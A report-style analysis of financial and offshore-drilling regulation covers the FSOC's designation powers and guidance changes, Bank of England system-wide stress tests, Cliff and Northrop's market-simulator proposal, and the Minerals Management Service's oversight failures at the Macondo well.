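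Bookstaber and colleagues also point out that deposit insurance largely solved the problem of ordinary bank runs, because insured depositors have no reason to react to bad news about their bank. In the graph, insurance removes an arrow. A regulator could use such a graph to look for other arrows to remove or weaken.

### What each kind of diagram can show

Many models of financial contagion represent institutions as points and the debts between them as lines. MIT News' *Using new models and big data to better understand financial risk* describes one by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi. They found that a densely connected network absorbs small shocks well but spreads large ones further than a sparse network does. These models show how a default passes from one institution to the next. The signed graph also shows how firms react before anyone defaults, and how a falling price can spread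 trouble between firms that owe each other nothing.

A safety control structure shows who is supposed to control whom, but the hedge fund does not control the money market funds, and neither controls the price. An analyst could examine each firm's control loop separately and find that all of them worked. The danger appears only when the analyst follows the arrows in the signed graph from one firm to the next and multiplies the signs.

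The graph of the bank-dealer, by contrast, has no regulator in it. It cannot show the split between the SEC and the Federal Reserve in the Bear Stearns case, or who has a duty to stop a fire sale, so it would be useless for a gap analysis. Zhang places the graph at the market level of a hierarchy that runs from equipment to society, and writes that such graphs become hard to apply at the levels of regulators and governments, where human decisions dominate. *Process Systems Engineering Beyond Chemical Plants* (2016), a conference abstract about the same method, names self-interest and limited understanding as the biggest challenges in applying it to people.

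Leveson's group uses system dynamics diagrams, the closest equivalent to the signed diagrams of Bookstaber and colleagues. In both, the signs alone do not show which of two opposing effects is stronger, a problem Leveson's group had with drug companies' user fees. Bookstaber and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add strengths to the arrows, but those strengths are made up.

According to the paper, the graph analysis discovered the fire sale and the funding run automatically. The computer found the loops, but the modellers had drawn every arrow in the graph, and economists had already described both patterns. A stronger test would be a network too large to check by hand. The paper includes a diagram of one, with several banks, hedge funds and kinds of security, and argues that a computer could search it, but reports results only for the simple version.

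### A weather service for markets

*The Global Financial Markets* (2011), by Dave Cliff and Linda Northrop, reviewed the risks of computer trading for a UK government project. Cliff is a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, and Northrop worked on very large software systems at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2008 crisis is mostly background in their review. Their main case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 600 points within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than 20 minutes.

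They describe the markets as a system of systems, in which separate organisations build, run and change the exchanges, trading programs and risk controls, and nobody manages the whole. Even when each part responds to trouble as its owner intended, the responses can combine to cause a general failure. Bookstaber and colleagues later reached the same conclusion from their graph.

The review also compares the markets with NASA. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote a chapter of the Columbia board's report, used the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept warning signs that have not yet led to disaster. Cliff and Northrop argue that traders had similarly grown used to sudden price swings. In 2008, an industry report proposed circuit breakers for American markets, which would halt trading after a sharp price move, but the idea apparently met resistance until the Flash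 Crash. In the bank-dealer graph, a circuit breaker would temporarily interrupt the arrow from sales to prices.

Cliff and Northrop's main proposal was a national computer simulation of the financial markets, modelled on the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Forecasters run the same weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions. In Cliff and Northrop's example, 243 runs out of 1,000 produce snow, 429 produce rain and the rest stay dry, so the forecast is a 24 per cent chance of snow. A market simulator would run many thousands of times to search for rare combinations of events that lead to collapse, not to predict share prices. Regulators could train on it as pilots train on flight simulators, and perhaps test new trading programs before allowing them into the market.

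Cliff and Northrop's best evidence is a simulation of the Nasdaq exchange, which two researchers built before Nasdaq switched from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to cents in 2001. Events largely supported five of the researchers' six predictions, but the simulation covered only one planned change on one exchange. Cliff and Northrop suggest that a good enough model might have revealed the possibility of a Flash Crash in advance, which is plausible but untested.

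Cliff and Northrop acknowledged that the simulator might cost tens or hundreds of millions of pounds, and that people are much harder to model than weather. If everyone relied on one simulator, they warned, its errors would mislead them all at once. In October 1987 a Met Office forecaster told television viewers that no hurricane was coming, hours before the worst windstorm in southern England for over 250 years. Other countries' forecasters, using different models, had done better. Cliff and Northrop therefore suggested commissioning several independent simulators. They also noted that publishing the results would affect the market, because traders, unlike the weather, react to forecasts.

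### System-wide stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a given shock. A system-wide test also examines how firms' responses to the shock would affect one another. According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the Bank launched its first such exercise in June 2023, covering the markets for sterling government debt and corporate bonds. Its second, launched in December 2025, covers private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly.

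The Bank of England runs the second exercise in two rounds. Firms first estimate how a severe recession would affect them and report what they would do. The Bank combines their answers, works out the effect on the markets, and tells the firms how others would behave. The firms can then change their responses. In the fire sale example, two rounds would be enough to distinguish the normal market from the crisis, because the fund's second sale is much smaller than its first in the normal market and much larger in the crisis.

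The exercise also avoids a mistake in the SEC's test of Bear Stearns, which assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral, because the Bank can ask lenders what they would do. But lenders can only say what they expect to do, and participation is voluntary. The private fund managers taking part account for about half of private credit to UK companies and a third of UK private equity buyouts, so much of the market is outside the exercise.

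In June 2026, the Bank of England sent participants in its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) a scenario describing a five-year global recession. In it, share prices fall by 35 per cent, inflation reaches 7 per cent and the British economy shrinks by 4 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reports that 46 firms agreed to take part.

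Poor feedback remains a problem. A House of Lords committee warned in January 2026 that there was not enough data on private markets. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, refused the committee's request to speed up the test. The Bank expects to publish its final report on the test in early 2027.

Like Bookstaber and colleagues and Cliff and Northrop, the Bank is concerned that firms' reactions could amplify a shock. But its account of the second exercise cites neither work, and the shared concern does not show that either influenced the design. The Bank asks real firms about one scenario, whereas a national simulator would run a model thousands of times. The Bank's method gives better evidence of how firms expect to behave, but it is much less likely to find a dangerous combination of events that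 nobody has thought of.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank might test the effects of AI next. Asking firms what they would do may work less well in that test. Cliff and Northrop warned that automated trading can turn a small crisis into a large one before people can respond.

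## The Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2010 to 2026

The Bank of England looks for dangers that arise between firms by asking the firms how they would react to a shock. In the United States, Congress gave this search to a committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main law passed in response to the financial crisis, created the council and the Office of Financial Research, which collects and analyses data for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers thought that gaps and silos among the regulators had kept them from responding to threats before the crisis, and saw the council as a way to make them work together.

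### A committee above the regulators

The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which has nine other voting members. Eight of them lead agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the regulators of banks, credit unions and futures trading. The ninth is an independent insurance expert. Five nonvoting members advise the council, including the research office's director and three state regulators.

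Congress left the existing agencies in place, each with its own laws and staff, and put a committee of their heads above them instead of creating the single oversight body that Spencer recommended. The council can ask the SEC to change a rule, but the SEC decides. The council's own office is tiny. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) gives its fiscal 2027 budget as $9.3 million, which also pays for the insurance expert's office.

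No published STAMP analysis of the council appears to exist, so this analysis is the report's own. The law gives the council three goals: to identify risks to the country's financial stability, to end the expectation that the government will shield investors and creditors when a large firm fails, and to respond to emerging threats. It does not define financial stability, so the council's members have to decide for themselves what counts as a threat, and their successors can decide differently.

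The council's strongest control action is designation, which places a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter standards. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary's, so the Secretary can block it even if the other nine members vote in favor.

The council can also recommend that a regulator apply stricter rules to an activity at all the firms it oversees. The regulator must adopt the rules or explain in writing why it has not. The council can get feedback by collecting information from its members and requesting data and analysis from the research office.

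### Hazards that belong to no single firm

In the bank-dealer model, a fire sale could grow even though the hedge fund and the trading desk each followed a sensible rule. Designating the hedge fund would not remove the feedback loop, because other funds would still sell when prices fell. A recommendation to regulators fits this hazard better, since it can cover everyone who engages in the dangerous activity. But a regulator can refuse to follow it, and some activities have no regulator with authority over them. The council therefore has a strong control action for single companies and a weak one for the market as a whole.

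The council has come close to formally using its weaker power, which is to recommend rules to another agency, only once. Money market funds, which lend cash for short periods and let investors withdraw daily, suffered a run in 2008. In 2012 the SEC's commissioners could not agree on a reform, so the council published a draft recommendation. The SEC adopted its own rules in 2014, and the council never issued a final version. The draft probably helped, which suggests that the council can influence a reluctant agency without being able to command it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes heavy withdrawals from the same type of fund in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve again had to step in. The SEC changed its rules a second time in 2023.

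### What the research office made visible

American regulators did not have data on every segment of the repo market, where the run on Bear Stearns took place, until 2025. FindKnowDo's *OFR Researchers Size U.S. Repo Market at $12.6 Trillion* reports that they gained data on one segment in 2015, on another in 2018, and on the last in two stages, in December 2024 and May 2025. The last segment, loans that two firms arrange directly with no clearing house between them, turned out to be the largest, at about $5 trillion a day.

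In the new data, nearly two-thirds of these loans had a zero or negative haircut, meaning the lender had handed over at least as much cash as the security was worth. Some of this may be harmless, because nearly a third of the lending is between companies in the same group, and some lenders measure their protection across all their dealings with a client. The Financial Stability Oversight Council still judged that these loans could amplify losses in a shock.

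When markets turned volatile in early 2025, the research office searched the data for signs that heavily indebted investors were being forced to sell, and reported to regulators every day. Data like these could replace some of the invented figures in the bank-dealer model. But in its 2025 report, the council acknowledges gaps in the data on some cash pools that resemble money market funds. Such pools hold more than 40 per cent of American commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt.

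### Four companies designated and released

The council has designated four non-bank companies.

| Company | Designated | Released | What ended the designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | Its assets had fallen by more than half, and it relied far less on short-term borrowing |
| AIG, an insurer the government had rescued in 2008 | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council judged that AIG, by then smaller, no longer posed a threat |
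| Prudential, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council changed its assessment |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge overturned the decision |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can make a company safer. General Electric sold most of the lending business and cut back the kind of borrowing that had destroyed Bear Stearns, though it also had commercial reasons for leaving finance. Prudential, by contrast, was no smaller when the council released it than when the council designated it, so one of those two decisions was a mistake.

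MetLife sued. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had not considered how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, although it had promised to do so in its 2012 guidance. She also faulted it for assuming large losses without estimating them properly and for ignoring what designation would cost the company. Her first point has force, because a regulator should follow the method it publishes. But the legal test is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat", which seems to assume that the distress occurs. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court decided what the law requires.

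The case also showed how slow designation is. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the final stage of review, and the council designated it 17 months later. Bear Stearns collapsed eight months after its first public trouble. Designation is therefore too slow to stop a run, though it can reduce the risk from a company that is still healthy.

No company has been under designation since October 2018, although the council still designates the clearing houses and payment systems that handle many of the market's transactions.

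### Rewriting the tests

The council's published guidance describes how it will use its power. The council can change this guidance by a vote, and has done so each time the White House has changed parties since 2016. The latest version is the proposed *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
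|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to deal with a risky activity before considering any one company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designates only if the expected benefits justify the costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimates how likely the company is to get into serious trouble | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Severe damage to the wider economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

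None of these versions changed the law, but each made it easier or harder for the council to act. In 2019 the council expected to consider designating a company only in rare instances. The 2023 version removed the obstacles, but the council designated no companies under it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) traces the cost test and the likelihood test in the new proposal to the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. Because the MetLife judge held the council to its own guidance, stricter guidance would also give the next company more grounds to sue.

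The likelihood test could decide most cases. Suppose that a large insurer's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and that designation would halve the chance of failure but cost $200 million a year. If the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, designation is worth $250 million a year and passes the test. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, designation is worth $125 million a year and does not pass. No one can tell which chance is right from the record of a company that has never failed. Once trouble is obvious, the estimated chance will be high enough to justify designation, but by then the company may have no time to raise capital or change how it borrows.

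The 2026 proposal adds another step before designation. The council would tell a company, or its regulators, what they could do to remove the threat, and give them time to do it. This might repeat the GE Capital result without a formal designation. However, Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The proposal does strengthen the activities-based approach in one respect, because in some cases the council would write to the responsible regulator about a risk and ask for a written answer by a set date.

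### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later.

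Designation was not relevant to these failures, because the Federal Reserve already supervised Silicon Valley Bank and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised Signature. But the council's remit includes risks from large banks, and this risk was spread across many banks. The FDIC had reported that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their securities at the end of 2022. The chairmen of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both sat on the council. It could have recommended a common response to falling bond prices combined with uninsured deposits, but it issued no such formal recommendation.

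The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, had not made it fix the problems they did find, and had worked under weaker standards since a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own rule changes. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The FDIC's review of Signature also put poor management first, and admitted that staff shortages had delayed some examinations. The GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that both regulators had seen problems but had been too slow to escalate them. The SEC had likewise been too slow to act on problems it saw at Bear Stearns.

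Two years later the council drew a different lesson, saying in its 2025 report that the failures showed how concentrating on management and governance can distract examiners from more direct risks. The record supports this only in part. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that examiners had issued six findings on Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity in late 2021, three on its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022, and one on interest rate risk that November. Examiners had noticed the financial dangers, though they were late on interest rates, but they did not force the bank to act. The governance findings were relevant too, since the bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

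The council's reading has influenced policy. It urged the banking agencies to concentrate on material financial risks, and in August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted standards with that focus (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule also raises the threshold for formally criticizing a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). These changes might help examiners spend their time better. But in 2023 examiners' failure to act forcefully was a bigger problem than their lack of focus, and a higher threshold for criticism could delay warnings further.

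The government's emergency response also bypassed the council. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended protecting all deposits at both banks, and on 12 March the Treasury Secretary agreed, using a power older than the council.

### Growth as part of stability

Scott Bessent, who became Treasury Secretary in 2025, has changed the council's purpose. In his letter introducing the 2025 report, he argued that financial stability depends on economic growth and economic security, and that regulators rarely consider the combined burden of their rules. Under the 2026 proposal, the council would treat a rule that holds back growth as a possible threat to stability. This resembles the FDA's choice between two risks. Growth makes debts easier to repay, but it can also hide danger, as successful launches did at NASA, because few loans default in a boom even as borrowing and prices rise.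 The 2025 report describes the prices of shares and other assets as high relative to fundamentals, and the council proposes to add asset valuations to the vulnerabilities it watches.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to publish the proposal. In July, it was still working toward a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting.

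The research office has shrunk sharply. It had also cut staff during Donald Trump's first term, when Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog* reported a plan to go from a peak of 217 people to about 140. Staffing later recovered, and GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, counted 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 that September. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* plans for the equivalent of 72 full-time staff in 2026 and 2027. The technology centre takes the largest cut, from 68 to 22. The office has also closed a platform it had designed for all the council's agencies to analyse data together.

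Levies on large financial companies pay for the office, so shrinking it does not reduce the government's deficit, as Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) notes. Republicans in Congress tried to eliminate the office's funding in 2025, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work and that the council could do its own research. The Senate's procedural adviser ruled that the measure did not belong in that year's budget bill. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former chairs of the Federal Reserve, had written in defence of the office.

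The office still collects the new repo data, so the council has not lost that sensor, but the office has fewer people to interpret the data. One current and one former employee told Government Executive that the data team was down to a few people. The office's own performance measures would not show this kind of decline. For example, they record that it answered 100 per cent of the council's requests on time in 2025, which it could also do if the council made very few requests.

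### What the council has said about AI

The council set up a working group on AI in late 2025 to find ways for AI to make the financial system more resilient and to monitor the risks AI poses. The first task includes finding uses for AI within the agencies and identifying rules that get in the way of firms adopting it.

The council's public statements so far have concentrated on the first. In spring 2026 the council's office and the Treasury held four meetings with banks, technology companies and regulators. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) quotes Christina Skinner, who runs the council's office, as saying that old regulations can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk". A bank that cannot use AI to detect an intrusion may indeed be easier to attack.

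The 2025 report mentions risks including misuse by malicious actors, cyberattacks, and losses at financial firms that hold AI company shares priced in expectation of strong future earnings. It also warns that small banks may come to depend on AI systems they do not control. Its passage on risks does not mention that many firms' trading systems might react to a falling price in the same way within seconds, which is the danger most like the fire sale. No single firm would see that danger in its own records, so it is a natural subject for the council.

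### How much power it should have

Supporters of restraint argue that the agencies know their own markets better than a committee does, and that singling out one insurer raises its costs but not its rivals'. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes Skinner's argument that the proposal uses the agencies' expertise and gives non-banks certainty about how the council will treat them. Bessent has also complained that earlier annual reports described nearly every major market as a vulnerability. That is a serious criticism of any monitoring system, because people stop responding to constant warnings.

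Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, argues that the council is withdrawing just as problems appear. In Mortgage Professional America's *Bessent targets FSOC in push to loosen market guardrails*, she cites the recent bankruptcies of the subprime car lender Tricolor, the car parts maker First Brands and the home improvement company Renovo. These failures did not spread through the financial system, so they are weak evidence that the council needed to step in. Her case is stronger on non-bank lending. The council itself says that complex bank rules have pushed lending toward non-banks, and designation, its only direct power over those companies, matters more as they do more of the lending.

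Both sides accept that the council should look for risks across whole markets, but they disagree about what it should do when a regulator fails to deal with one. Supporters of restraint would keep designation as a last resort, and even then the chair, a member of the president's cabinet, could veto it. The council that wrote the 2023 guidance wanted the option of using any of its powers first. Neither approach would let the council order an agency to act, a power that a single overseer would have had in 2023. But that overseer might have made the same misjudgement as the Federal Reserve's supervisors, and nobody would have been left to correct it.

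Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators* predicts that this will change the outlook for financial oversight. Democrats will be able to question the council's members and defend the research office's budget, but the president's appointees will still hold the votes on designation.

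## The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon, 1982 to 2026

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, decided where companies could drill for oil and gas at sea, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the safety of the rigs. Combining these roles in one agency was nearly the opposite of the design of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which sits above many regulators but cannot command them. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well, which BP was drilling off Louisiana in about 5,000 feet of water, and the rig Deepwater Horizon exploded. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico.

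A month later President Barack Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also concluded that federal oversight had been failing for years.

### One agency with three jobs

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS by order in 1982, shortly after an official inquiry found that the government was losing a great deal of money in unpaid royalties, its share of the value of the oil. The new agency combined the work of two Interior bureaus, one that had sold offshore leases and another that had supervised drilling and collected royalties. Congress never passed a law setting out what the agency was for. Rebecca Watson, a former assistant secretary of the interior, told The Denver Post (2010) that the MMS had "an uncertain foundation".

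The law on offshore drilling gave the MMS two goals that could conflict, the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas and the protection of people and the environment. By 2010 the MMS had separate divisions for revenue and for offshore operations, but the heads of both reported to the same director. According to the blog post *Why Agencies Fail*, the lead engineer in the offshore division approved drilling plans, and environmental scientists who wanted changes had to go through that engineer.

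Petroleum News put revenue from federal oil and gas leases at about $13 billion a year and counted about 60 inspectors for some 3,500 rigs and platforms in the Gulf. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Panel urges tougher offshore regulation* (2010) reports that the Interior Department's OCS Safety Oversight Board counted 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or about 55 facilities each. The board's members included the department's acting inspector general. On the West Coast, five inspectors covered 23 platforms.

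The work had also become harder. The Gulf had 65 producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in 1985 and 602 in 2009, while the number of inspectors stayed about the same. Inspectors told the board that operators pressed them not to record violations. They also said that distance and Coast Guard security rules prevented surprise visits, so companies usually knew when inspectors were coming.

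### Nine decisions at one well

Drilling crews use the weight of heavy mud to hold back oil and gas. They line the finished hole with steel pipe and pump cement around the pipe as a seal. BP planned to leave the Macondo well and return later to produce its oil, so the crew had to replace the upper part of the mud with seawater. They first ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure in the well to see whether the cement would hold. The readings were abnormal, but the crew attributed them to a "bladder effect" and carried on.

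Seawater is lighter than mud, so replacing mud with seawater reduces the pressure that holds the oil back. If the mud weighs 14 pounds a gallon and the seawater 8.6, each foot replaced lowers the pressure by about 0.28 pounds per square inch. BP decided to set a second cement plug unusually deep, 3,000 feet below the sea floor, and to remove the mud before setting it. With 5,000 feet of water above, the crew had to remove 8,000 feet of mud, which would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,250 pounds per square inch. If they had set the plug first, the well would have had two cement seals when the pressure fell, instead of a single faulty one. The last barrier, a stack of valves on the sea floor called the blowout preventer, failed to close the well.

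The National Commission listed nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo. A safer alternative existed in every case, and in seven the riskier choice saved time. According to the list, the MMS was involved in only one decision, the depth of the second plug, which it approved. BP, Halliburton and Transocean made the other eight themselves.

### Where the oversight failed

The MMS's approval of the plug is the clearest case of a permit that the agency did not challenge. A plug 3,000 feet down is not necessarily dangerous, but this one was dangerous in combination with early removal of the mud and a doubtful seal at the bottom. A reviewer who checked only the depth would have missed this. The MMS had the power to refuse the permit, so the fault lay in how it used that control action.

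The agency had no comparable power over most of the other decisions because its rules did not cover them. Federal offshore regulations included nearly 100 standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US agency lets oil industry write offshore drilling rules*. Adopting industry standards saves a small agency work but leaves the same gaps in its rules. In her testimony to a Senate committee, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson (2011) said she had been surprised by the industry's lack of standards, for example for cementing. Federal rules also had no detailed requirements for testing cement and did not require a negative-pressure test, according to the commission's passage on the MMS, reprinted in the blog post *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS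 failure* (2011).

Both gaps mattered at Macondo. Halliburton, perhaps with BP's agreement, did not wait for the results of a stability test on the cement, and the rig's crew had no agreed procedure for interpreting the pressure test. Rules could have covered both, so the gaps are closely linked to the decisions made there.

The MMS's thin technical skill is harder to tie to a single choice. William Reilly, one of the commission's chairmen, said that federal regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). The blowout preventer is the best example. The National Academies found that neither the industry nor the MMS had responded properly to earlier studies and accidents showing that these devices were unreliable. Marine Technology News reports that the Chemical Safety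 Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later found that pressure differences had pushed the drill pipe off centre, so the blades meant to cut it could not seal the well. Better-trained inspectors might have missed this less obvious problem too, but they would have been more likely to act on the known failures.

The MMS tried to gain more control. Under several administrations it proposed requiring companies to run a documented safety management system covering their contractors' work as well as their own. The industry objected, and the agency adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. A proposal to collect more data on accidents also failed, after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The National Commission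 noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate among comparable offshore industries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

A safety management rule might have made BP check the work that passed between its own engineers, the cementing contractor and the rig's owner, including the cement test, or it might have produced only paperwork. Leveson had served on the panel that examined BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which found that BP already had a safety management system for its refineries but that the system needed improvement.

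The conflict between safety and revenue is the agency's most quoted flaw and the hardest to connect to the well. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes the commission's other chairman, Bob Graham, as saying that it "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". In 2009 the MMS approved BP's exploration plan for Macondo under a standing exemption from detailed environmental review, which fits an agency keen to start drilling. But that review would not have covered the cement or the plug, and none of the nine decisions the commission lists shows an official weighing royalties against safety. The commission describes a slower effect, in which politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted quick permits pushed the agency toward development over many years.

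### Which system studies reach the regulator

Leveson drew the safety control structure for Macondo in her May 2011 testimony. The hazard was an uncontrolled surge of gas up the well. The diagram shows the MMS as the body that approved plans and issued permits. She observed that these powers could have given the agency partial control, "at least theoretically". She did not examine what its officials believed or why they approved the plug, because the testimony was mainly about how to prevent another spill.

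She advised giving companies the main responsibility for safety, with the regulator checking that they meet it, because companies can affect a well much more directly than officials can. She recommended that an independent body write the industry's standards, and that companies police one another as American nuclear plants have done since the Three Mile Island accident. She also suggested a version of the Federal Aviation Administration's system, in which approved engineers, some of them employed by the manufacturers, certify work on the government's behalf. This would ease a shortage of skilled inspectors, but it depends on the engineers' independence. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised the agency for leaving too much of the certification to Boeing.

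The commission wanted safety cases for very deep water, difficult geology and the Arctic. A safety case is a document in which an operator argues that a particular installation is safe, and regulators around the North Sea rely on them. Leveson objected that people who set out to prove a system safe look for evidence that it is. She cited the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which partly blamed the aircraft's safety case. A safety case does oblige a company to explain its decisions, which BP did not have to do for most of its nine. But a regulator needs skilled staff to find flaws in the argument, and the MMS had too few.

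Most of Leveson's testimony agrees with the commission, as expected, since she advised it and helped write its chapter on the industry. She mistakenly gives 79 oil spills in the Gulf between 2006 and 2009, or about six a year. The commission's figure is 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, which does come to about six a year. Her point still holds, because an event that happens every two months is not a remote possibility, even if few such events end in disaster.

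Pereira, Morgado and colleagues (2015) used CAST in *STAMP Analysis of Deepwater Blowout Accident* to map the control structure from Congress down to the well and list each controller's responsibilities, inadequate actions, context and mistaken beliefs. The driller's entry is fairly full and includes a shift change, delays, pressure to cut costs and the "bladder effect". The MMS has one row, which records that it had no rules specific to deep water and accepted blowout preventer tests that did not match the conditions of use. The columns for its context and mistaken beliefs are empty, so the analysis does not explain why the MMS acted as it did, which a CAST analysis is supposed to do.

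Pereira and colleagues conclude more broadly that production moved into deep water faster than the safety controls changed. Budget figures support this, as the National Commission found that the MMS's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation had stayed level or fallen over 20 years while deepwater production boomed.

Other inquiries used similar ideas but did not apply the method itself. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) cites Rasmussen and Leveson on the difference between preventing falls and preventing catastrophes. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout Disaster* traced the failures to decades of organisational history. No published study appears to analyse the MMS as closely as Couturier analysed the FDA.

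### Money, skill or mission

The article *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* argues that Watt's 1982 merger led directly to the spill. The rival explanation is that the agency's staff was too small and knew too little, and that the agency would have failed with any mission. CSB (2016), the Chemical Safety Board's report on Macondo, treats competence, funding and independence as separate problems.

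Several countries have combined these tasks or divided them, which allows a rough comparison.

| Country | Who held the tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Department of Energy licensed oil fields and oversaw safety until 1991 | In 1988, 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform, and an inquiry recommended moving safety to the national workplace safety regulator |
| Norway | One directorate did both until 2004, but answered to different ministries for resources and for safety | In 1980, 123 people died when a rig capsized; Norway has had no rig disaster on that scale since, before or after the split |
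| Canada (Newfoundland) | One board does both | A 2010 inquiry into a helicopter crash that killed 17 people recommended a separate safety agency, but the governments kept the single board |
| Australia | A national safety authority had been separate since 2005 | In 2009 the Montara well leaked for more than ten weeks; the safety authority's remit did not include the integrity of wells |

Norway's experience suggests that one agency with two missions need not fail. Its directorate had two chains of command, which may have mattered more than the shared building. Separation was not enough in Australia, where dividing the work left the wells with a territory government that oversaw them poorly. Comparing four countries cannot settle the question, because they also differ in how much they spend and how many companies they oversee.

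The evidence from Macondo divides in a similar way. A shortage of money and skill best explains the missing test rules and the unchallenged plug, but not the blocked safety management rule, because the agency had the staff to write that rule and kept trying to adopt it. The opposition came from the industry, though, not from the agency's own revenue division. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan stresses the political and public pressure to develop offshore oil. If that pressure was the main cause, it would also have kept the inspectors' budget low, and dividing the agency would not have removed it.

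Michael Bromwich, who took over the agency in June 2010, gave a third account. He conceded that the rules had been too weak, but said the spill "was not a governmental failure" and blamed the companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told*. In a control structure, the rules can be too weak and the companies still at fault, because the companies controlled the well directly and the regulator was supposed to notice when they did it badly.

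### Three bodies, 2010 to 2026

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. The agency took a temporary name, and its royalty collectors moved to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue that October. In October 2011 the rest became two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold leases and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement approved drilling permits and inspected rigs.

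The separation was only partial, because Salazar put revenue under one assistant secretary but left leasing and safety together under another, so their chains of command still met one level higher than before. The National Commission had wanted more separation and asked Congress to establish the safety body by law, with an engineer or other technical expert as director for a fixed term of five or six years, but Congress never passed the law. The commission also wanted the industry to pay for its regulators through fees, which then covered about 3 per cent of the agency's budget, although such fees carry the same risk of dependence as the FDA's.

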